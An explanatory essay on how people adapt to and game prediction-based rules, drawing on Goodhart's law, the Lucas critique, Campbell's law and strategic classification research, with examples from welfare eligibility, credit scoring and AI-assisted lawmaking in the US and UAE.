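# Goodhart-style adaptation: why rules that people can game undermine prediction-based policy design

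## Using past behaviour to write rules

When a rule-maker turns a statistical pattern in past records into a rule, people may have a reason to change whatever the rule measures. The resulting change in behaviour is called Goodhart-style adaptation, after Goodhart's law, a maxim about measures that fail once officials rely on them. The pattern can then weaken or disappear, and decisions based on it go wrong. This can happen wherever an authority uses a formula to make decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or which restaurant gets an inspection. Since 2025 it has also become a practical question for legislation, because at least one government plans to have AI track the effects of its laws and propose amendments.

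Predicting from records is an old practice that often works well. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, begins with the astronomer Edmond Halley, who in 1693 used the parish records of Breslau to make a table of how many people of each age were alive there. King William III was raising money at the time by selling life annuities, which pay a fixed sum every year until the buyer dies. He charged every buyer fourteen times the yearly payment, which was too little for the young and too much for the old. Halley showed how to work out a price for each age, without needing a theory of why people die when they do. It also helped, though the textbook does not dwell on this, that the price of English annuities had not affected how people in Breslau lived or died, and that buyers could not change their age to get a lower price.

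### From records to an eligibility rule

Suppose a welfare office has money for households that cannot cover food and rent. A household's monthly shortfall is the gap between what it needs and what it has. This shortfall is the *outcome*, which the rule-maker wants to know but cannot observe when it decides. The office can observe *features*, such as reported income, household size or the number of calls to a helpline. For one past year, caseworkers also used household accounts to work out the real shortfall of each household in a sample. The records that pair these households' features with their outcomes are the *training data*.

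The office now fits a formula. With one feature and three households (the figures are invented), the best straight line is 440 minus 0.3 times reported income:

| Reported income (dollars) | Real shortfall | Shortfall by formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 330 | 320 | 10 |
| 800 | 180 | 200 | −20 |
| 1,200 | 90 | 80 | 10 |

"Best" means the line has the smallest total *squared error*, which is the sum of the squared misses. Here the total is 100 + 400 + 100 = 600. A flatter line, 400 minus 0.25 times income, has a total of 1,400. Squaring stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling and makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

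The office then turns the formula into a rule. It will pay 150 dollars a month to any household for which the formula gives a shortfall of at least 200 dollars, which means any household that reports 800 dollars or less. This is a *learned rule* because its content comes from a statistical fit. The office publishes the rule and starts to enforce it.

The method is sound up to the choice of the cut-off, because the households in the sample filled in their forms when nothing depended on the figure of 800. Once the rule is published, the data no longer describe the people it applies to, because applicants know that reporting 801 dollars means losing 150. Enforcement gives them a reason to act on that knowledge. A household that earns 1,000 dollars, partly in cash, has a shortfall of 140 by the formula, so it should not qualify. It leaves 200 dollars of cash pay off the form and qualifies, although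 its real shortfall has not changed. A second household turns down a shift to qualify, and its income really does fall. Both households show *adaptation*, which is any change in behaviour that the rule causes, honest or not. Only the first was *gaming*, because it changed the feature (reported income) without changing the outcome (the shortfall) in the way the feature suggests.

How much people game a rule depends on the feature it uses. Few people will have a child to get 150 dollars a month, and wages are hard to hide where employers report them directly to the state. The *cost of gaming* is the money, effort or risk it takes a person to move a feature by a given amount. If it is high enough, the old records may still describe applicants quite well.

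### Umbrellas and rain dances

Economists who study policy have mostly looked for causes, comparing what happens with a measure to what would have happened without it. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued that many decisions need only a good forecast. In their toy examples, a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is.

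They put the difference into one equation. Let $X_0$ be the decision, $Y$ the outcome (rain) and $\pi(X_0, Y)$ the payoff. The effect of the decision on the payoff is

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0,Y)}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The first term is the direct value of the decision, which depends on how much rain falls, so estimating it requires a prediction of $Y$. The second is the value of a change in the rain times the decision's effect on the rain, so estimating it requires causal knowledge. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so the second term is zero and the decision requires only a prediction. For a rain dance, the first term is zero because the dance has no value apart from any rain it brings.

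Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers used 65,395 of the 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010 to fit a formula with 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the rest. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused, and predicted deaths in the following eleven. In that period, 4.2 percent of all patients died. Among the 1 percent whom the formula ranked as riskiest, the figure was 43.5 percent according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives 56 percent, but the table's figure fits better with the statement that this group accounts for a tenth of all futile operations. In a simulation, giving the riskiest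 tenth of patients' operations to other eligible patients averted 10,512 futile procedures a year and redirected 158 million dollars.

Governments find the approach attractive because of results like this. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the return on public money spent on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They found that each was a "free lunch", with large benefits at no net cost to the state. They thought this justified more research and careful evaluation, but not necessarily rolling the algorithms out.

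The equation captures one reason the umbrella is an easy case, which is that carrying one does not bring rain. It omits a second reason, which is that clouds do not change their appearance because somebody is using them to decide. People can change the inputs to a prediction even when the rule does not affect the outcome being predicted. A Medicare rule against paying for high-risk operations would hardly change who dies within the year, but the formula's inputs come from claims that doctors and hospitals file, so a surgeon who wanted to operate would have a reason to record fewer grave diagnoses. Kleinberg and colleagues also list the targeting of health inspections among their promising uses, and cite work that predicts restaurant hygiene from online reviews. Once a restaurant owner knows that reviews bring inspectors, the owner has a new reason to influence what the reviews mention, and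 can do so without cleaning the kitchen.

In the paper's notation, the past and new cases all come from the same distribution, $G$. This assumption fails if people respond to a published rule, because the new cases then come from a different distribution, which depends on the rule. The usual safeguard in machine learning, which Kleinberg and colleagues used, is to test a formula on records held back from the fitting. This shows whether the formula has merely memorised its training data, but the held-back records also come from $G$, so a formula can pass the test and still fail once it is in force.

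The weights inside the formula pose a related problem. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that machine learning methods aim at accurate predictions and guarantee little about the coefficients, which need not reflect causes. This is harmless while the formula is secret. If people in greater need called the helpline more often in the old records, the welfare office's formula may well give calls a positive weight, which will improve its forecasts. Once the office publishes the formula, applicants learn that calling helps their application.

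The paper deals with decisions where forecasts suffice, so none of this refutes it. Near its end, it leaves for further study how people change their behaviour as regulators or police change their algorithms. Susan Athey's survey *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* also discusses manipulability alongside prediction policy problems, and contrasts machine learning with the methods economists use to judge untried policies.

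That contrast is between two sorts of model. A *reduced-form* model, such as the welfare office's line, records how variables moved together but not why. A *structural* model describes what people want, what their options cost them and what they know, and derives from these what they would do under a new rule. A structural model for the welfare office might assume that households want money, know the cut-off, and bear a cost of 50 cents, in effort and the risk of a fine, for each dollar of income they hide. A household that earns 1,000 dollars then gains 50 dollars by hiding 200, because hiding it costs 100 and the benefit is 150. At an income of 1,100 dollars the gain is zero, because hiding 300 costs as much as the benefit brings in. So, if they are able to hide that much, all households that earn between 800 and 1,100 dollars will report 800.

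The straight line does not show this. The structural model does, but its accuracy depends on the figure of 50 cents, and the old records contain little evidence about that figure because nobody in them had this reason to hide income.

### Drafting a law, setting its numbers, choosing it

A machine can draft the wording of a rule whose content people have already settled, set the numbers in a rule, such as the 800-dollar line, or choose the rule itself and revise it as results come in. *Automated lawmaking* means letting a machine choose or revise the content of binding rules, so it does not include drafting aids. The distinction matters because the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's case against automated lawmaking, like the worry about adaptation generally, concerns content based on past behaviour, and a chatbot that puts a senator's idea into statutory language doesn't predict how anyone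 will behave.

AI drafting is already common in the US Congress. Senate staff can use chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Roll Call (2026), and one Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot. In August 2026 Politico reported that AI-written bills were overwhelming the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers take longer to fix such drafts than they would to write them from scratch. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* discussed that report alongside the office's own testimony. Small errors in these drafts can have large effects. For example, a bill that defines "state" as the fifty states can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from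 a federal programme.

It is harder to tell how much work AI has added. Politico cited a 72 percent rise in requests, but that figure covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress. Over the first 13 months, requests rose 5.7 percent, to 23,239. Neither chamber is known to have voted on a bill written entirely by AI. The content of bills has not visibly changed either. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker finds wide adoption of AI but no difference in the bills that members propose.

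Still, drafting choices can also be policy choices. A former head of the House office noted that a pot of money could be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, and he expects AI to miss that nuance. Picking one may look like a drafting detail, but it is a policy choice. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026), Ward Hussey, for decades the chief drafter of US tax law, used to question staff about such choices before he wrote a word. When an office goes straight from an idea to a chatbot's text, it mostly skips that conversation, and some of the choices are left to the software by default.

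A proposed constitutional amendment in California runs into the same difficulty. Maggy Krell, a member of the state Assembly, planned to introduce it on December 7, 2026. As NPR reported in *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026), the amendment would forbid AI to replace human decision-making in lawmaking but would let legislators use it for research, analysis and help with drafting. This is narrower than the ban on AI writing the state's laws that headlines described. A law that broke the ban would be invalid, but Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that a machine had made the decision. The amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers and then voters' approval.

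Officials were using statistical fits to set the numbers in rules long before chatbots existed. Medicare pays private insurers more for members with costlier conditions, and it sets each condition's weight by regressing past spending on past diagnoses. Officials choose the form of the rule and adopt the weights that the regression produces.

Examples of machines choosing or revising rules are less clear-cut. In July 2025 the governor of Virginia ordered all state agencies to use software from the start-up Vulcan Technologies in a drive to cut regulation by a third, as McQue reported in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* (Vulcan's chief executive has disputed what the article says about two other clients.) The software scans existing regulations and guidance for text to streamline. It therefore helps choose what to revise, but it works from the text of the rules,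 not from records of how people behaved under them.

The United Arab Emirates has announced plans that go further. In April 2025 it said that AI would help write new laws and amend old ones, and it set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the project, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). A government white paper followed in January 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, the system would draft legislation within limits that humans set, measure the effects of each new law in real time against defined metrics, and feed the results into decisions on whether to adjust it. The system would therefore learn from behaviour that its own earlier rules had shaped. If firms can move the metrics without changing what the metrics are meant to measure, the officials who review the proposed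 adjustments will be working from the same misleading figures as the system.

Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the Emirati Cabinet, said in a speech that the government was still developing the system and aimed to make it available in 2027 (*مريم الحمادي*, published in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan on November 20, 2026). She described agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own, which would find gaps in the law, propose drafts for specialists to review and track how laws work in practice. The goal is to shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70 percent.

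In December 2026 the UAE issued a decree-law that lets federal bodies use AI to make decisions without first amending each statute. Al Amir (2026) reports in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* that AI may not exercise these bodies' discretionary powers and that humans must oversee its output. Al Bayan's fuller account in Arabic, *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026), mentions an exemption for AI that only generates content, analyses information or offers suggestions, and has no independent power to act. A plain drafting tool therefore probably falls outside the decree, but whether the planned legislative system does too would depend on how much it can do by itself.

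## Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and Campbell's law

In 1975 and 1976 the British economist Charles Goodhart, the American economist Robert Lucas and the American psychologist Donald Campbell each described a problem with learning from behaviour that one's own rules have shaped. Their three claims concern different things and give different reasons to expect a learned rule to fail, though later writers have often treated them as one.

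### Goodhart and the money supply

In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, depending on which kinds of bank deposit are included. Each country tended to choose the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some deterioration was unsurprising after an oil shock and a property boom and bust. But Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he found it remarkable how the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

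Goodhart was working at the Bank of England when he presented *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted in 1984) at a conference in Sydney. The paper dealt with Britain, where the authorities had adopted a new approach in 1971 and found it "troublesome and at times unhappy". He remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside, and says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

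The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In her example, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second in their exams, the less that grade distinguishes between them.

Strathern's wording changed the point in two ways. First, it concerns the quality of a single measure, whereas Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities, money and incomes, which could break down even if the money figures were perfectly accurate. Second, it replaces "control purposes" with a target, which is narrower, because an authority can use a regularity for control without setting anyone a target. The welfare office in the earlier example uses what households report to decide who gets money, but it doesn't want them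 to report 800 dollars. Strathern's sentence, taken literally, doesn't cover that case, although Goodhart's does.

### Campbell and the corruption of indicators

Campbell studied how to evaluate social programmes. In 1976 he proposed what he called pessimistic laws, which he said applied at least to the United States. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to corrupt the social processes it is supposed to monitor.

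Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. A school experiment in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Some police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. They could do so by leaving a complaint off the books until somebody had solved it, or by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose work Campbell cites, believed many of these confessions were false.

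The burglar's case shows why Campbell had a second law. The clearance rate became less accurate, and justice also got worse, because a burglar who confessed to more crimes could receive a lighter punishment. Goodhart's law does not cover this second kind of damage.

Campbell's cases all involve problems that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often such problems occur. He did compare two sources of figures in Chicago, where people distrusted the voting figures, despite elaborate precautions against fraud, but trusted the census, which had few precautions. He thought this was because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently. He also thought a few indicators, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to distortion even though people used them, and he wanted researchers to find out why.

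### Lucas and the tax cut

Lucas was writing about the large statistical models that economists had begun to use to compare policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote such a model as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ is what the government sets (such as a tax rate), $\varepsilon$ is a random shock and $\theta$ is the set of fitted numbers, like the 440 and the 0.3 in the welfare office's formula. To compare two policies, economists put in different values of $x$ and kept $\theta$ the same. Lucas objected that $\theta$ reflects decisions people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. If $\lambda$ describes the rule that policy follows, then $\theta$ is a function of it, $\theta(\lambda)$, and changing the rule changes $\theta$.

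His easiest example is consumer spending. He took from Milton Friedman the theory that people spend according to their *permanent income*, roughly what they can expect to have in the long run, and save any windfall. In a simple version, observed income $y$ is permanent income $y_p$ plus an unrelated temporary part $v$, and people spend exactly $y_p$. An economist who fits a line to past spending and income will find the slope

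$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y_p)}{\mathrm{Var}(y_p)+\mathrm{Var}(v)}$$

Suppose that past income had a permanent part with a variance of 30 and a temporary part with a variance of 70. The slope of spending on income is then 30/100, or 0.3, which describes the old data correctly. People with 100 dollars more than average spent about 30 dollars extra, because typically 70 of the 100 dollars were a windfall.

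The government now announces a permanent tax cut of 100 dollars a year for everyone. The forecast from the fitted slope is 30 dollars of extra spending per person, but people spend the full 100 because the cut is permanent. For a one-off rebate of 100 dollars, the forecast is still 30 dollars, which is too high because people save the whole rebate.

The taxpayers have adapted without gaming anything. They applied their old way of deciding to a new situation, and they did not conceal anything or try to influence the forecast, which most of them have never heard of. Refitting the line would give a different slope, but only once the data included the new policy's effects. For example, if lasting tax changes raised the permanent part of the variance from 30 to 70, the slope would become 70/140, or 0.5.

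In Lucas's own version, the economist also uses income from earlier years, so the forecast improves as the higher income enters the records. Lecture slides from Stanford, *The Lucas Critique*, show that the model captures only part of the response at first. For example, if people discount next year's income by 5 percent and each earlier year counts 0.737 times as much as the one after it, the forecast is 30 dollars in the first year, 48 in the second and 62 in the third, and it approaches 100. But Lucas showed that if the tax cut grows every year, the forecast can stay wrong by a constant proportion forever.

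The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much a tax credit would raise business investment, assuming that firms would regard the credit as permanent. But a government fighting a recession wants firms to regard it as temporary, so that they invest now instead of later. Lucas considered a credit that is typically unavailable for five years and then available for one. He calculated that making it available would have about 4.5 times the effect that Hall and Jorgenson's method implied, though he expected realistic delays to reduce that figure somewhat.

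The most famous application is to the Phillips curve, the statistical relationship in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. In Lucas's model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for a rise in the relative price of their own product. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. If people expect 2 percent inflation and get 4, output rises by 1 percent. If such surprises are common, the data seem to show a dependable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. But a government that aims for 4 percent inflation every year gains no extra output once people expect it.

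Lucas accepted that the models made good short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could be used to compare policies. He also thought economists could predict the response to a new policy only if it was a settled rule that people understood, so policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

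### Where the three claims differ

Goodhart's claim applies only when an authority uses a regularity for control, and it doesn't explain why the regularity then fails. Lucas's reason is that people's best decisions depend on the policy in force. His argument doesn't require anyone to use an indicator. The tax cut above, for example, went to everybody regardless of their figures. Campbell's claim is about pressure on the people who produce a number or have something to gain from it.

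Goodhart believes that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is somewhat more general, because the authorities may change their behaviour too. Once they announce a target, they have a reason to overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

In the welfare example, the Lucas critique applies to the household that turned down a shift, and an audit of its forms would find nothing wrong. Campbell's law applies to the household that hid cash pay, which inspectors might catch. Goodhart's law covers both cases, so it is little help in choosing a remedy. Fernández-Villaverde uses the Lucas critique to argue against automated lawmaking.

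### Four ways for a measure to fail

A measure can also stop tracking its goal even when nobody has responded to it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways that pursuing a measure can destroy its relationship with the goal it stands for.

The *regressional* variant comes from noise. Suppose a ministry rewards the schools with the highest test scores, and half of the variation in scores is luck. The winning schools will tend to be lucky as well as good. A school that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points better than average, and its score next year will probably be closer to that level.

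Selection of lucky results may partly explain Goodhart's own observation. Central banks chose the measure of money with the most stable past relationship to incomes, and some of that stability was probably luck. The relationships for the chosen measures would therefore probably have weakened more than the others even if no bank or borrower had reacted. A formula fitted by regression is less exposed to this problem because it predicts the average outcome at each value of the feature, which already allows for the noise. The problem returns when officials try many formulas and keep the one that looks best.

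The harm from this depends on how often the measure is very wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that if errors follow a normal distribution, the measure loses its value only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If huge errors are common enough, stricter selection can produce worse choices. They calculate that in such cases even a measure with a 0.99 correlation to the goal may be unsafe for picking fewer than the top 14 percent. To pick the top 1 percent safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995.

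In the *extremal* variant, a relationship holds in the usual range and fails outside it. The welfare office fitted its line to households that reported incomes between 400 and 1,200 dollars a month. For an applicant who reports no income, the line gives a shortfall of 440 dollars, the highest possible. But some of these applicants are students whose parents pay the rent, and their shortfall may be zero. An office that gives priority to the largest estimated shortfalls will select these students.

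The *causal* variant arises when the rule-maker's own intervention breaks the link between a measure and the outcome it predicts. Suppose children with many books at home do well at school, mainly because parents who care about learning buy books. If a ministry posts fifty books to every home, the number of books becomes a worse guide to which children will do well, whether or not families use them.

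Only the *adversarial* variant requires another person with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras. The Texarkana contractors and the household that hid its cash pay are also examples of this variant.

So regressional and extremal failures need only selection by the rule-maker, while causal ones need an intervention. Gaming is therefore only one possible explanation when a learned rule does worse in use than in testing. Lucas's taxpayers are hard to place in this scheme because they respond to the policy but are not opposed to the government and have no interest in the measure. The causal variant seems the closest fit, since the government's intervention changes the relationship, though it does so through people's decisions.

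### How much the Lucas critique matters in practice

Few economists dispute Lucas's logic, but they disagree about how large the effect is. Estrella and Fuhrer examined this question empirically in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (1999), published in 2003 as *Monetary Policy Shifts and the Stability of Monetary Policy Models*. The US Federal Reserve changed how it conducted policy in October 1979, under its new chairman, Paul Volcker. If Lucas's effect is large, models that ignore expectations should have gone wrong at about that time.

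The two economists compared small models of US inflation and output, using data from 1966 to 1997. A *backward-looking* model is a reduced-form model that predicts each variable from past values, the practice Lucas attacked. A *forward-looking* model is a structural model that includes people's expectations, the remedy he inspired. The table gives p-values for the hypothesis that a model's parameters stayed the same across the policy changes. A p-value below 0.05 is conventionally treated as evidence that they changed.

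| Model | Split at 1979 | Splits at 1979, 1982 and 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.0015 | 0.013 |

The models that were supposed to survive a change of policy were unstable, while the backward-looking model appeared stable. It also fitted far better, and its predictions of inflation after 1979 had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation. But when Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, they found moderate evidence of instability in the backward-looking model too, with a p-value of about 0.02, so the result is less clear than it looks in the table. They also warned that a model that has survived past changes of policy may not survive new ones.

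In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2002, published in 2005), Rudebusch asked whether such tests would detect the effect if it were there. He simulated economies in which the Lucas critique held by design. People were forward-looking, and halfway through each run the central bank changed its rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and checked for a break with the standard Chow test. In 5,000 runs for each combination of economy and rule, the test typically found a break 6 percent of the time, compared with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. The highest figure for any combination was 15.8 percent, which rose to 45 percent when he roughly doubled the sensitivity of output to interest rates.

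The weakness of the test was only part of the explanation, because the estimates had hardly changed. Rudebusch concluded that a backward-looking model can hold up well even when people are fully forward-looking, if policy changes only moderately and the economy is not very sensitive to policy. He added that such a model might be unsuitable for judging a policy outside historical experience.

Lubik and Surico (2006) gave the main reply in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, partly on statistical grounds. The Chow test assumes that a model's typical error is the same size before and after the break. But the US economy became much calmer after the early 1980s, and the test can miss a real change in the coefficients if the size of the errors changes too. Once Lubik and Surico allowed for this, they found that the Lucas critique mattered in both simulated and actual US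 data.

Estimates for the 1970s often imply that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than one point for each point of inflation. Rudebusch's method could not handle such a weak response, so he raised it to 1.1 in two of his three pairs of rules. Lubik and Surico kept it at 0.4. In their model, many paths for inflation are then consistent with what people expect, and a move to a tougher policy changes the behaviour of the whole economy. Rudebusch's simulations therefore left out what may have been the most important feature of the historical change.

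The statistical correction seems right, and it makes the earlier findings of stability much less reassuring. But finding that coefficients changed does not show how much worse a policy would have been if officials had relied on the old ones. Structural models are not a safe alternative either. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Hurtado asked whether a modern structural model would have helped the policymakers of the 1970s more than their Phillips curves did. He found that most of its supposedly fixed parameters drifted too.

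Evidence about interest rates is a poor guide to how strongly people will respond to an eligibility rule. Few households change how they live because a central bank reacts somewhat more strongly to inflation. But a household just above the welfare office's income limit knows that reporting a few dollars less is worth 150 dollars a month. Rudebusch's point still applies to eligibility rules: the size of the problem depends on both how far the policy moves and how much behaviour depends on it.

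Researchers may be able to estimate the response without a complete model of what people want. McKay and Wolf (2021) showed that, in a broad family of economic models, it is enough to know how the economy reacts to surprise changes in current policy and to news about future policy. Under their assumptions, a researcher can use this evidence to work out what a different rule would have done, and the Lucas critique does not undermine the answer. The evidence is hard to get because researchers have usually observed only a few kinds of policy surprise, and a welfare office that has never had an income cut-off has observed none.

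## Gaming, real improvement and sorting

Whether adaptation breaks the relationship from which officials learned a rule depends on what people change. In *gaming*, people change the feature the rule uses without changing the outcome. In *improvement*, they raise the feature by changing something that affects the outcome, so the outcome changes too. In *sorting*, the mix of people who apply or stay changes, but no individual's feature or outcome does.

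A hypothetical lender illustrates the difference. Of 100 past borrowers with a credit score of 600, 60 repaid, and of 100 with a score of 700, 90 repaid. The lender announces that it will lend only to people who score 700, and the next 200 applicants are otherwise like the past borrowers.

| Response | Applicants at 700 | Would repay | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Gaming: 50 typical people at 600 reach 700 and are no more reliable | 150 | 120 | 80% |
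| Improvement: the same 50 become as reliable as others at 700 | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Sorting: 40 good payers at 700 go to a lender with less paperwork | 60 | 50 | 83% |

Sorting is easy to miss because an auditor who checked every file would find nothing altered. It can also help the lender if the people who leave are mostly bad risks.

The same act can be gaming under one rule and sorting under another. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, cite Virginia Eubanks's argument that if a child welfare risk score counts a family's past use of food stamps or public housing, parents may avoid those services for fear of looking dangerous. This is sorting for the food stamp office, which loses applicants who need food stamps. It is gaming for the child welfare agency, because the family's score falls although the child is no safer.

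These three responses don't cover every case. The household that turned down a shift to qualify for the welfare payment was not gaming the rule, but its lower income was not an improvement either.

### Hard cases

Whether a student who crams for an exam is gaming it depends on which outcome the examiner cares about, and at what date. Cramming is improvement if the examiner wants to know what the student can do that week, but mostly gaming if the examiner cares about what the student will remember in a year. Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, divides test preparation into seven kinds, which range from working more effectively to cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want only the first three (working more effectively, teaching more and working harder). The others include coaching and shifting effort towards what the test covers, and these may also teach students something.

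A borrower's card company reports balances to the credit bureau on the 25th of each month. She owes 900 dollars on a card with a limit of 1,000, pays off 800 on the 24th and borrows the 800 again a week later. That is gaming, because her usual debt hasn't changed. Leaving the balance at 100 would have been improvement, since a smaller debt is easier to repay. The bureau receives the same figure on the 25th in both cases, so only data from later months can distinguish them.

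Dishonesty is a poor test of whether someone has gamed a rule. Suppose a welfare office cannot observe wealth and counts televisions instead. A household that hides its television has lied, and an inspector might catch it. One that sells its television and keeps the cash has told the truth, but it has gamed the rule just as much because it is as wealthy as before. People could also game England's window tax, levied from 1696 to 1851, without lying. Windows were easy to count from the street and roughly tracked the occupant's wealth. A householder who bricked some up broke no law and hid nothing, but his rooms were darker and his wealth was unchanged except for the cost of the bricklayer. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) cites a study of this tax among its examples of failed incentive schemes.

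The hardest case to classify is an applicant who finds somebody else's unpaid bill on her credit record and has it removed. Her score rises but her reliability doesn't change, so the definition, read literally, counts this as gaming. Yet her score now predicts repayment better. It seems best to treat corrections separately and reserve "gaming" for changes that don't repair an error. Corrections can still distort the data a little, because people correct only the errors that hurt them.

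### Why the distinction needs causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues turned the distinction into a formal test. Their example is a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. In the company's records, people with more contributions are more skilled. This could be because skilled programmers tend to contribute, or because contributing makes people more skilled. If the company starts to reward contributions, applicants will contribute more in either case, but they will become better programmers only if contributing builds skill.

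The test compares the average outcome before and after people respond to a rule $f$:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

If $I(f)$ is above zero, the rule encourages improvement. Miller and colleagues call everything else gaming. Their definition is broader than the one here because it includes both the corrected credit record and the refused shift.

Past data alone usually cannot show which of two linked variables affects the other. Miller and colleagues proved that reliably designing rules that cause improvement requires determining this. Their argument considers a method that takes past data and people's costs, and either finds a rule that causes improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose contributions and skill are known to be directly linked, skill is the outcome, and the costs are set so that people can change only their contributions.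 If the method finds a rule, contributions must affect skill. If it reports that none exists, skill must affect contributions. Repeating this test for every directly linked pair reveals the direction of every link.

The proof assumes that whenever one thing affects another, some change to the cause would raise the effect on average, which is true in many standard models but not all. The paper notes that the only barriers to the task are the usual ones in finding causes, which experiments can overcome. A rule-maker who doesn't look for causes has to guess at them, and plausible guesses can be wrong. For example, the paper cites evidence that employers who rewarded punctuality did not get the higher productivity they might have expected.

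People can still game a rule that uses only features that cause the outcome, because the rule-maker may see only a report of those features. Income affects a household's shortfall, for example, but the household that left its cash pay off the form still gamed the rule. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* does offer some support for rules built on causal features, showing that they have the lowest possible error after any sufficiently large adaptation when the noise in the outcome is bounded in a certain way.

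A rule can also cause improvement without using a causal feature. Suppose practice makes programmers skilled, skilled programmers contribute more, and contributions themselves teach nothing. The company scores only contributions. In a model by Miller and colleagues, with numbers filled in here, raising practice by $a$ and contributions by $b$ costs an applicant

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 - ab + 1.25b^2)$$

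and each unit of contributions is worth 1. The $-ab$ term means that it is cheaper to do both together than separately. An applicant who only pads contributions does best with $b = 0.8$ and gains 0.4 after costs. One who also practises does best with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, and gains 0.5. So applicants practise, and their skill rises by 0.5. With a different cost formula they would only have padded, so the company needs to know people's costs as well as the causes.

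Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, try to handle gaming and improvement together without labelling each feature in advance. They assume that people who reach a new value of a feature become as likely to succeed as those who already had it. With a single feature, the most accurate cut-off then lies between the one that ignores adaptation and the stricter one that would be best if all adaptation were gaming. Being somewhat stricter improves accuracy because people who adapt stop exactly at the cut-off. The cut-off that ignores adaptation sits where the chance of success is about half, so raising it a little moves them to a point where more of them will succeed.

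*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) also supports strict rules when people really improve. If a rule accepts only values at which everyone is qualified, anyone who improves enough to be accepted will be qualified too. Both papers help a rule-maker who already has good reason to expect improvement. But the welfare office most needs to know whether a household that reports 800 dollars is as poor as households that reported 800 before the rule, and it can't learn that from either paper.

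### How a rule can steer effort

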